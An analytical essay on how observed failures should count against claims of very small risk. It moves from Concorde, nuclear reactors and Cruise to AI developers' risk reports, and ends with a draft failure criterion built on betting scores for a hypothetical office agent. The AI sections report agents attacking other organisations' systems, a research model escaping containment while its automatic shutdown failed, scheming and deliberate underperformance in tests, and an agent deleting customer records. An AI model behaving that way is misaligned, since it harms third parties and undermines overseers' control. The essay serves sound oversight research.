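The worst of these tyre bursts happened at Washington in June 1979. The manufacturer then studied the danger and concluded that tyre bursts were more likely and more harmful than the authorities had assumed when they certified the aircraft. Airlines had to fit stronger tyres and wheels and a system that warned of low tyre pressure, and tyre failures became rarer. But the manufacturer also judged the risk of fire to be limited, because debris would make only small holes and the fuel would leak slowly. After further tests in 1980, engineers decided that the underside of the wings needed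 no extra protection. The manufacturer had allowed only for small punctures from outside, but in 2000 the blow from the tyre drove a surge through the fuel that pushed a piece of the tank about 30 centimetres square outwards.

BEA concluded that nobody could have predicted the accident, even from a deep analysis of the earlier incidents. The sequence was strange, since the metal strip had fallen off another airline's aircraft five minutes earlier, and mechanics had not made or fitted it correctly. But objects on the ground had caused 19 of the 57 earlier tyre failures, so a tyre bursting on debris was quite ordinary for Concorde.

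The investigators acted on this broader description. Three weeks after the crash, they and their British counterparts recommended grounding Concorde because the destruction of a tyre "is not an improbable event" and could have the same result again. The authorities in both countries immediately suspended Concorde's certificates. They didn't have to estimate a crash rate first, because they knew how the accident had begun and how often accidents began that way.

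The airlines lined the fuel tanks, protected the wiring near the wheels and fitted a new kind of tyre. Concorde flew again from 2001 until its retirement in 2003 (Thomas, 2023, *There Was No Market For Concorde*). It didn't crash again, but that is little evidence that the repairs worked. Two years at its earlier average rate would be fewer than 7,000 flights, and even an unmodified Concorde would probably have completed those safely.

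### Nuclear accidents and the calculated risk

Checking a claim of very small risk against an industry's whole operating record avoids having to judge it from one event. In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. The estimated risk is usually tiny because several safety systems must fail together for the damage to occur.

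*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compares claims of very small risk with the record of commercial reactors worldwide. The makers of three designs intended for India claimed core-damage rates between 1 in 10 million and about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years and, by Raju's count, had eight core-damage accidents, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years.

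He assumes that accidents are independent and happen at a constant rate, and he starts from a prior on which all rates up to some high limit are equally likely. If *n* accidents have happened in *T* reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than a claimed rate *L* is then very nearly

(*LT*)^(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1)!,

provided *LT* is small. For the claim of 1 in 10 million, this gives about 1 in 10^31. Three of the eight accidents happened at Fukushima after the same tsunami in 2011, and if they count as one, the probability is 4 in 10^24.

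This prior is unfair to the industry, because it gives almost no weight to very low rates. Even if there had been no accidents in those 15,247 reactor-years, the same method would have given the claim a probability of only 0.15%. But Raju's conclusion doesn't depend on the prior. At a rate of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents is 0.0015, and the chance of six or more is about 2 in 10^20.

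Raju also tried a model in which reactors become steadily safer as the industry gains experience, by a factor of up to 50. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the probability that the French company Areva's claim of 1 in 1.4 million is right rises from 3 in 10^18 to 1 in 10^11. (He dates Three Mile Island and Chernobyl two years too early, which hardly matters here.) In another test, he assumed that French reactors were twice as safe as the rest and had released no large amounts of radioactivity. The probability that Areva's figure for such releases was right was still below 1 in 10^18.

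### Whether old reactors test claims about new ones

The industry's defenders reply that these accidents happened in older reactors, while the claims are about newer designs. Raju's model of improving safety doesn't fully answer this reply, though he thinks it does. The model limits improvement to a factor of 50, so it could hardly support the makers' claims that their accident rates are about 700 to 5,000 times lower than the historical average.

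It is fairer to compare the older reactors with the risks that engineers calculated for them. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, put these risks at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as core-damage accidents. Raju's list also includes three partial meltdowns in France and East Germany.

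| Claimed rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 15,247 reactor-years | Chance of at least 3 | Chance of at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 20% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% | 6 in 10^12 |
| 1 in 1.4 million | 0.011 | 2 in 10^7 | 5 in 10^21 |

The record based on the shorter list is compatible with the highest of the older estimates but not the lowest. The last row, though the most dramatic, tests a claim that nobody made about those reactors.

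Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from only a few accidents, so they looked at 99 nuclear events that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000. They compared the costs of these events with those that earlier risk assessments had predicted. Events costing over a billion dollars had happened roughly 100 times as often as predicted. Sornette and colleagues suspect the assessments miss cascades, in which one failure makes the next more likely.

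The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be about 1 in 85 billion. The failures were not independent, because the same tsunami caused all of them.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, describe several other replies from specialists in risk assessment. One is that most assessments have a limited scope and may cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. Fukushima does not refute an assessment that left out tsunamis, but such an assessment never gave the overall probability of an accident. The makers of two of the new designs can't use this defence because, as Raju notes, their figures include external hazards.

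Specialists also argue that there is no stable accident rate to measure, because every reactor is different and the industry learns from each accident. This argument has some merit. Wheatley and colleagues compiled 174 accidents and found that the rate of costly ones per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. But Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers price risks even though their customers also learn from accidents. They also found that the typical accident has become cheaper since about 1980, but extreme ones have become relatively more frequent. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

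No operating record could confirm the new claims in any useful time. The industry would need about 4.2 million reactor-years without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year. Buyers of a new reactor therefore have to rely on the calculation, and the old record shows how the same method performed before. A maker who wants more trust than that record supports has to explain what the new assessment includes that the old ones missed.

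### How far off the estimates were

Past cases also give some idea of how likely a failure is when the safety argument is flawed, a probability that Ord and colleagues found hard to estimate.

Boeing made a claim much like the office agent's rate claim when it estimated that the batteries of its 787 airliner would give off smoke once in 10 million flight hours. As Raju recounts, it happened twice in 52,000 hours, and the whole fleet stopped flying. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. US investigators later found inadequate testing and flawed technical assumptions, according to the House Transportation Committee.

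| Harm | Claimed rate | Observed rate | Observed ÷ claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a shuttle | 1 in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 | about 1,500 |
| Smoke from a 787 battery | 1 in 10 million hours | 2 in 52,000 | about 400 |
| Core damage, older reactors | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | 3 in 15,247 | 2 to 20 |

An auditor can therefore reasonably suppose that a flawed argument might understate the risk a hundredfold or a thousandfold. The shuttle was a precedent for the office agent's auditor, who feared that the rate might be a thousand times the claimed limit.

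These ratios probably exaggerate the usual error, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 produces failures early and is more likely to be noticed than one that is wrong by a factor of two. Rates calculated just after a failure also tend to be too high, because the failure prompted the calculation. For example, Concorde's recorded rate would have been zero if it had retired in June 2000.

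### The claims that held

People investigate accidents, but when a safety claim holds, usually nobody goes back to check whether the argument for it was good. A reader of accident reports could therefore easily conclude that nearly all claims of very small risk are wrong.

Suppose 1,000 developers each argue that their system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that this figure is correct if the argument is sound, but that the real chance is 1 in 2 if the argument is flawed. If 10 of the arguments are flawed, we should expect five disasters among those 10 systems and about one among the other 990. If 100 are flawed, we should expect 50 disasters among those 100 systems and about one among the other 900.

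| Arguments that are flawed | Disasters that follow from a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 98% |

Investigators would blame a flawed safety argument for most disasters whether 1% or 10% of all such arguments were flawed. A long list of damning inquiries therefore supports suspicion of the argument after a failure, but an auditor can't use it to work out which figure was right before release.

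Inquiries also find mistakes that had nothing to do with the accident. In Concorde's case, the BEA found that mechanics had left a part out of the landing gear a week before the crash, that the aircraft was about a ton overweight and that the first officer's licence was out of date. It concluded that none of these had contributed. Investigators might find just as many mistakes if they took apart an aircraft that had landed safely. A flaw found after a failure is good evidence against the argument only if it explains the failure.

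It would help to examine safety arguments for things that hadn't failed, and Feynman did some of this. Challenger's main engines had worked perfectly, but he checked them for the weaknesses behind the booster's failure and found the same slow relaxation of standards. Inspectors had found cracks in turbine blades, which the FAA would have counted as failures. NASA came to count only complete breaks, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman also examined the shuttle's flight software and found careful, independent testing and no such decline. Two examples are far too few to estimate how often safety arguments are weak, but they show that an argument can be weak without an accident and that a close look doesn't always find a weakness.

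An auditor also can't assume a claim is sound just because no accident has contradicted it. When Raju wrote, India's reactors had run for 394 reactor-years without a major accident, and Indian officials called the record impeccable. A former head of the country's Atomic Energy Commission had put the chance of an accident at "1-in-infinity". The record had hardly tested that claim, because reactors exactly as dangerous as the world average on Raju's count would have had an 81% chance of running that long without core damage.

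Measuring how often safety arguments are flawed would require choosing the arguments without knowing how they turned out and recording each one's exposure. Regulators may already have suitable data. The FAA often makes forecasts like the one it made for the 737 MAX, including for defects that never caused another accident. Comparing all of these forecasts with what followed would show how often the FAA's estimates were too low, and would give future auditors a better starting point than a guess.

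## What AI developers claim and how they have responded to failures

Checking forecasts against what happened works only if the forecasts contained numbers. Developers of the most capable AI systems publish hundreds of pages about risk but mostly state their conclusions in words such as "low".

### The claims and their forms

In a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls sabotage risk, the risk that the model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered sabotage and other dangers, and a second report followed in August. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four ratings had risen since February, though neither was above "low".

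OpenAI also states its standard in words. In its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, it promises not to release a model with "High" capabilities until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". At the next level, "Critical", the same standard applies while the model is still in development. OpenAI first rated a model "Critical" in September 2026, as its *Path to Astra* explains. The model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release.

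Google DeepMind's framework uses alert thresholds, which are test results meant to warn that a model may be approaching a dangerous capability. The survey *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the 2025 wording, which says that when a model reaches a threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. A single test result can therefore trigger a decision, but this rule doesn't commit Google DeepMind to any estimate of the probability of harm.

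Some statements come close to impossibility claims. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had designed its network controls so that a single compromise "does not, by itself, allow for unauthorized access to the internet". Anthropic made a broader claim that month, which one clear counterexample would refute. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

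When developers do give numbers, these often describe a safeguard or a test rather than the chance of harm. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, a claim that a single slower halt would contradict. Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method could cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. This is not a failure rate for ordinary use. If it were, "under 1%" would allow the office agent nearly a million failures in 100 million sessions.

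### What "very low" could mean

Other fields have official numerical definitions for similar phrases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%. In European medicine leaflets, a "very rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. Anthropic's "very low" could reasonably mean any of these.

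Suppose an auditor puts a 5% probability on Anthropic's argument being flawed and thinks a flaw would make the harm 50% likely. Suppose the harm then happens once during a model's deployment.

| Meaning of "very low" | Score against the claim | Probability that the argument was flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 21% |
| 1% | 100 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.6% |

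If "very low" meant 10%, a significance test with a 5% cutoff doesn't reject the claim, and the auditor still thinks the argument was probably sound. If it meant 1 in 10,000, the auditor is almost certain the argument was flawed. Adding "but not negligible" rules out the smallest probabilities but doesn't specify which probability was meant.

After a real catastrophe, nobody would wait to agree on a number before stopping the model, but the number would matter for deciding whether to trust the other "very low" ratings Anthropic had reached in the same way.

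The phrase also doesn't specify how much exposure the rating covers. If the rating applies to each model separately and the company releases ten models with independent risks, a 10% risk per model gives a 65% chance of at least one catastrophe. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per model gives a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

The evaluation group METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and agreed with the rating, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a short record can't help us choose between the rows of the table, because even if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, the chance of getting through five weeks without one would be about 99%. It is better evidence about lesser incidents, which should be more frequent if the model is badly misaligned.

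### How Anthropic revised its ratings

One of Anthropic's threat models concerns an AI model that has access to an organisation's systems and tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, after three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

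The three attacks didn't strictly contradict the February rating, since a very low risk isn't zero. Anthropic treated them as evidence that the risk was higher than it had thought, much as a Bayesian would, and raised the rating from "very low" to "low". But outsiders can't check whether that was enough, because they don't know how much more risk "low" represents.

Anthropic made a second revision that didn't depend on anyone being harmed. For eleven months, it had left its filters against biological weapons switched off on platforms where contractors chat with its models to provide feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now says that the risk in February was "low", not "very low" as it had published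 at the time. The February argument relied on the false assumption that it covered every place where the models were in use.

A difference between "low" and "very low" can also come from a mistake. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card (a published description of a model and its safety tests) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had described alignment risk as "low", but the body of the document described it as "very low", according to the change log in Anthropic (2026). Someone who read only the uncorrected summary would have seen the same rating that Anthropic later gave a risk when real incidents led it to raise its assessment.

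### Whether any observation could contradict the claims

Some of Feakins and colleagues' complaints suggest that AI safety claims are untestable, though they don't say so outright. One complaint is about what counts as a hazardous event. An influential proposal for AI safety cases defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. If it does, only a disaster on that scale could contradict the office agent's safety case, even if the agent deleted the records of one customer after another.

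They also warn of "paper safety", a term from the inquiry into the Nimrod crash for safety cases that merely confirm what their writers already believed. They credit AI researchers with rigorous testing and don't accuse them of aiming for paper safety, but they worry that a developer who starts writing the safety case only when the model is finished will look for reasons to release it.

The worst AI risks also have no obvious upper limit on their severity, which is a problem because engineers usually assess a risk by combining its probability with its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a catastrophe is infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it seems to make the risk infinite. They turn to a principle from British safety regulation, which requires a company to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. This may be a sensible way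 to decide whether to release a model, but one failure can't refute a developer's claim to have met the requirement, because it shows that some risk remained, which the developer had already accepted. To refute the claim, a critic would have to find an affordable precaution that the developer had passed over, and could do so before anything went wrong.

The argument in Anthropic's August report would be hard to overturn with a single failure. As the essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reconstructs it, Anthropic separates the misalignment it has already seen, which it considers concerning but not catastrophic, from misalignment it hasn't found. It argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. When testers find a new kind of misbehaviour, Anthropic can add it to the known group. Only finding misalignment that was both severe and pervasive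 would contradict the claim, and a single incident rarely shows that a problem is pervasive. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, the evidence may never appear.

Claims can also go out of date before much evidence has built up. METR points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the February report covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April. The February claims still applied to Opus 4.6, but within about two months they no longer covered the model people had most reason to worry about.

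Still, Anthropic has revised two of its ratings in light of what it learned, so evidence can count against these claims. The weakness is that the company itself decided which discoveries mattered, and how much, after it had seen them.

### The case for using words

Developers have good reasons to avoid putting numbers on the worst risks. The FAA can count crashes, but there has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate a rate. A developer could calculate the risk as nuclear engineers do, but it would have to guess most of the inputs, and such calculations can be far off even for reactors, whose components engineers know well.

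The models also keep changing. OpenAI says it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A failure rate for last year's model may reveal little about a newer model with abilities that nobody has studied.

Stating a guess as a number can also make it look like a measurement. Boeing's estimate of how often 787 batteries would emit smoke was precise, but too low by a factor of several hundred. Surveying experts doesn't necessarily help. In its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR cited its own earlier work on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys, meaning answers in which things given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Even Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments, and expect many of the quantitative methods used elsewhere in safety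 engineering to work poorly for AI.

These are strong arguments against publishing a figure such as 1 in 3,700, but weaker ones against publishing a range. A developer who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 could say so without pretending to know more, and readers could then rule out the first row of the table. If the developer says only that the chance is "very low", a regulator who has to act on that must guess the number.

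The arguments hardly apply to lesser failures, which happen often enough to be counted. By October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A developer with that much experience can estimate how often its agents exceed their instructions, even if it can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

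### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first response to failures that year was fairly small. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built for long tasks, which a limited group of staff had been using. The model had failed in ways that the company's tests before internal release hadn't captured, so the failures discredited the tests as well as the model. OpenAI took the engineers' approach. It suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

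That month, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks ended.

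OpenAI paused development in August because of both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level. Fortune reports that OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development at that level, so the company was partly following a rule it had set in advance. But the rule was based on what a model could do, so an attack by a less capable model wouldn't have triggered it.

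On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that one compromise would not be enough to allow such access. The failure is strong evidence against the design, though a defender could reply that OpenAI had described what it designed the controls to do, or that more than one safeguard had failed.

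OpenAI's monitoring partly worked. OpenAI had aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15. An employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Because OpenAI had made a definite claim about what would happen, one incident was enough to show that the shutdown couldn't be relied on, without an estimate of how often it would fail.

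OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). TechSpot reports more specifically that OpenAI would first check that its repairs worked and do more adversarial testing. The company also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one.

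OpenAI tested the new defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Reuters, the agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that the new system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The 35-second limit for halting a model's output is also a response to the slow shutdown in September.

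Those flaws were evidence that the defences had been weaker than OpenAI believed. Littlewood and Wright's rule for the reactor would have required a long run of failed escape attempts after the last repair, with the run getting longer for each flaw found. "Confident" doesn't imply any particular number of attempts. OpenAI set the condition and, eleven days after the failure, also judged whether it had been met.

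It is less clear whether the September failure should reduce trust in OpenAI's released models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* stresses that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, so it may misbehave in ways that a released model wouldn't. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and, for some risks, to models used inside the company, so a failure during training might not strictly contradict a claim about released models. It would still be a reason to doubt the claim if the released models depended on the same monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

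Anthropic, by contrast, considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as the measures described in its August risk report held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The same risk report disclosed the missing filters, and also that a few contractors had used Mythos Preview without authorisation through access that stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic evidently didn't regard these as failures that would require a pause, although its condition sounds like one that a single failure could break. Without a list of the measures that had to hold, readers can't tell which failures would have required one.

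### The suspension of Cruise

The robotaxi that Koopman and Widen describe dragging a pedestrian belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver, though the company could still test cars in the state with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States.

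The department said that Cruise's vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had shown it video of the collision up to the car's first stop, but not of the car then pulling over with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise said it had shown the full video. In a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting to the national road-safety regulator a false report about the crash.

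The crash was inconclusive as a test of a failure rate. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, might otherwise recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash by then was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could have argued that it had been unlucky.

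The department didn't need to settle that question. It knew that the car had moved with a person trapped beneath it, which was dangerous however rarely it happened. It also had reason to doubt what Cruise told it. A regulator relies on the company for the number of miles driven, the number of failures and the details of each one, so if the company leaves out the worst part of one failure, the rest of its safety record becomes weaker evidence.

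An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website in June 2026, but TechSpot reports that the authorities didn't hear of it until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. Even if that is right, anyone who judged the company's agents by their public record during those three months would not have known about this failure.

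Cruise also had less control than OpenAI over when it could start again. The department told Cruise what it had to do to apply for its permits back, and said it wouldn't restore them until it was satisfied that Cruise had met those requirements. Cruise still didn't have its California driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

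## How to write the failure criterion into a safety case in advance

OpenAI set its own condition for resuming training after the September 2026 failure, then decided for itself that it had met that condition. A developer judging itself knows which conclusion would be convenient. After a failure, it can decide that the customer was to blame, that the agent had run more sessions than people thought, or that the claim was only about a long-run average. A failure criterion settles such questions before deployment by listing the observations that will overturn the safety case and what the developer must do if one occurs.

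Significance testers and bettors need some kind of failure criterion written in advance, because their methods rely on events named, or bets placed, beforehand. Bayesians and engineers can manage without one, but a Bayesian's estimates are more believable if made before the failure, and engineers must still decide beforehand which claims their indicators test.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme. The reviewers worried that the company would be working on many of those abilities. They recommend that the case explain which observed behaviour would make it invalid, and that reviewers ask how long the case is supposed to stay valid and why.

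### A draft for the office agent

The draft below uses the divided stake from the betting test, and the score is the bettor's running capital, which starts at 1.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Serious failure | The agent permanently deletes, discloses or pays out something without the customer's permission, or does anything else of similar harm |
| Near miss | A safeguard stops such an action, or staff completely undo it within a day |
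| Exposure | Completed sessions for paying customers since the release of the current version, from billing records |
| Bet | One unit, split equally between failure rates of 10, 100 and 1,000 times the claimed limit |
| Investigation | The score reaches 2 |
| Withdrawal | The score reaches 20, or a serious failure happens by a route that the safety case ruled out |
| Who decides | Three outside reviewers, whom the regulator picks before release; an event counts until they rule otherwise |
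| Action on investigation | The developer takes no new customers, a person confirms every deletion and payment, and outside investigators get the logs |
| Action on withdrawal | The developer withdraws the safety case within a day and limits the agent to reading and drafting |
| Reinstatement | A new safety case, a cause that investigators can reproduce in the old version but not the new one, and a clean trial run |
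| Expiry | Twelve months, or the next update to the model |

A developer could make a failure seem less significant by inflating the exposure count. Suppose each task has ten steps and the developer counts every step as a session. A first failure at 100,000 sessions then becomes one at 1 million, and the score drops from 156 to 15, which is too low for withdrawal. Billing records are a safer source for the count, because customers would object to paying for sessions they hadn't had.

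An event counts until the reviewers rule that it doesn't, so that a slow decision doesn't benefit the developer. The clause about routes to failure that the safety case had ruled out covers failures like the deletion through the backup tool, which contradict the argument no matter how long the agent had run before they happened.

Here is what the draft requires after a first failure:

| First failure at session | Score | Result |
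|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 156 | Withdrawal |
| 5 million | 2.4 | Investigation |
| 100 million | 0.0004 | Neither, unless the agent failed by a ruled-out route |

After a first failure at 5 million sessions, a second before about 7.2 million would lead to withdrawal. If the agent fails at exactly the claimed limit, the chance of ever reaching a score of 20 is about 1.5%. This is below the 5% bound from Ville's inequality because a failure that raises the score past 20 usually raises it well above 20. The chance of ever reaching 2 is about 9.5%, which seems acceptable for an investigation.

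The counter restarts with each version because a long record without failures would otherwise make it slower to detect that an update has made the agent less safe. Suppose the agent runs for 100 million sessions without a failure, and then an update makes it fail once per 100,000 sessions. By then the bettor has almost nothing left, so it would take six serious failures to bring the score to 20. If the bettor starts with a new unit for the updated version, the first failure would almost certainly be enough. The drawback is that every version brings a new chance, of up to 5%, that the developer will have to withdraw a true claim.

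Reinstatement is the hardest part to write. Few developers would wait for the 664 million sessions that Littlewood and Wright's calculation requires after one failure, so making a weaker claim is more practical. For a limit of 1 in a million, the same calculation gives about 6.6 million sessions, or about a week at a million sessions a day. The agent can run them in a trial mode where it proposes deletions and payments for a person to approve. The developer would then have to tell customers that the new limit is a hundred times higher, and some would leave.

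The trial has to use the new version. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model systems whose developers replace the model from time to time. In one experiment, the system was supposed to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. After a smaller model replaced the original, the miss rate was 9.9% when the system was set up with fresh data from the new model, and 16.4% when it reused the old model's data.

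### Setting the thresholds from costs

The thresholds of 2 and 20 depend on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose the office agent handles a million sessions a day. If it really fails once per 100,000 sessions, it harms ten customers a day, or 300 in the month it might take to discover the problem some other way. At $100,000 per customer, keeping the agent in service would cost $30 million. But if the claim is true, withdrawing the agent for two weeks would unnecessarily cost the developer and its customers, say, $6 million.

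Let *q* be the probability, before release, that the claim is false, *W* the cost of a wrongful withdrawal and *C* the cost of continuing with an unsafe agent. Withdrawal is the cheaper choice on average if the probability that the claim is false, multiplied by *C*, exceeds the probability that it is true, multiplied by *W*. Since the score multiplies the odds that the claim is false, this happens when

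score > ((1 − *q*)/*q*) × (*W*/*C*).

If *q* is 1%, the threshold is 99 × 6/30, or about 20. An investigation with restrictions in place prevents much of the same harm, so if it costs a tenth as much when the claim is true, its threshold is about 2.

| Probability of a false claim before release | *C* equal to *W* | *C* five times *W* | *C* fifty times *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
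| 1% | 99 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 200 | 20 |

If the threshold is below 1, the developer shouldn't release the agent at all, because the score starts at 1 and withdrawal is already the better choice.

A developer and a regulator will probably disagree about all three inputs, but for some failures this may not change the decision. If the cost ratio is wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the withdrawal threshold could be anywhere from 4 to 100, and a first failure at 100,000 sessions still exceeds it. A first failure at 100 million is far from any of the thresholds in the table. For a first failure at 5 million, the same error could determine whether there is an investigation.

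### Choosing the action after the failure

The people who write a criterion can't foresee every response to a failure. The deleted records might turn out to belong to a hospital, or an engineer might think of a remedy nobody had considered. Grünwald (2022) proves in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* that someone with an e-value can choose the action after seeing the evidence without losing the statistical guarantee.

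The rule is simple. Before the data arrive, fix the bet and a budget *B*, the largest average cost of overreacting that is tolerable if the claim is true. Afterwards, take the strongest action whose cost, if the claim is true, is at most

score × *B*.

The expected loss from overreacting to a true claim is then at most *B*, no matter which options someone proposes or how they came to propose them. This is because the loss from the chosen action never exceeds the score times *B*, and the expected score is at most 1 if the claim is true.

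With a budget of $300,000, a score of 20 justifies the $6 million withdrawal. A first failure at 100,000 sessions has a score of 156, which justifies a response costing up to about $47 million. The developer could then pay to audit every customer's records, even if no one had thought of it beforehand.

The p-value for the same failure is 0.001, and it is tempting to treat its reciprocal as a score of 1,000 and spend up to $300 million. Grünwald shows what goes wrong. Suppose three actions would cost 20, 100 and 500 times the budget if the claim is true, and someone takes the strongest one for which the p-value times the cost is within the budget. Those actions require p-values of at most 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. If the claim is true, the average cost is

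(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

times the budget. In another of his examples, the people who set the options propose more drastic ones when the evidence looks stronger, and the average cost is three times the budget. With enough possible actions, it has no upper limit.

This matters when the stakes become clear only after the failure, or when someone uses an old result for a new decision. For example, a hospital might read about the office agent's failure two years later while deciding whether to buy its successor. If there is only one possible action and everybody knew the stakes beforehand, an ordinary significance test is adequate.

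*Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) argues that any yes-or-no test whose level α is chosen after seeing the data amounts to rejecting the claim when an e-value reaches 1/α, unless some other test is at least as good. The paper also shows that measuring excess error differently leads to a different kind of evidence, so the result depends on what one wants to control.

Grünwald suggests setting the budget at the cost of failing to act when one should have. For the office agent this is $30 million, which would permit a $6 million withdrawal on release day, before any failure. The $300,000 budget is that $30 million multiplied by the auditor's 1% probability that the claim is false. A regulator who adopts Grünwald's rule to avoid arguing about prior probabilities may therefore end up arguing about them when setting the budget.

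The guarantee protects only against overreaction. Under Grünwald's rule, a developer can do nothing at a score of 156 without invalidating the guarantee. The criterion should therefore set the minimum response required at each score and allow stronger measures.

### Monitors for deployed models

Several research groups have built monitors that could supply the score. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, assign each of a model's decisions a loss between 0 and 1. The bettor's capital is multiplied at each step by

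1 + λ(*z* − ε),

where *z* is the loss, ε is the permitted average and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. If a serious failure has a loss of 1 and everything else a loss of 0, this is the office agent's bet.

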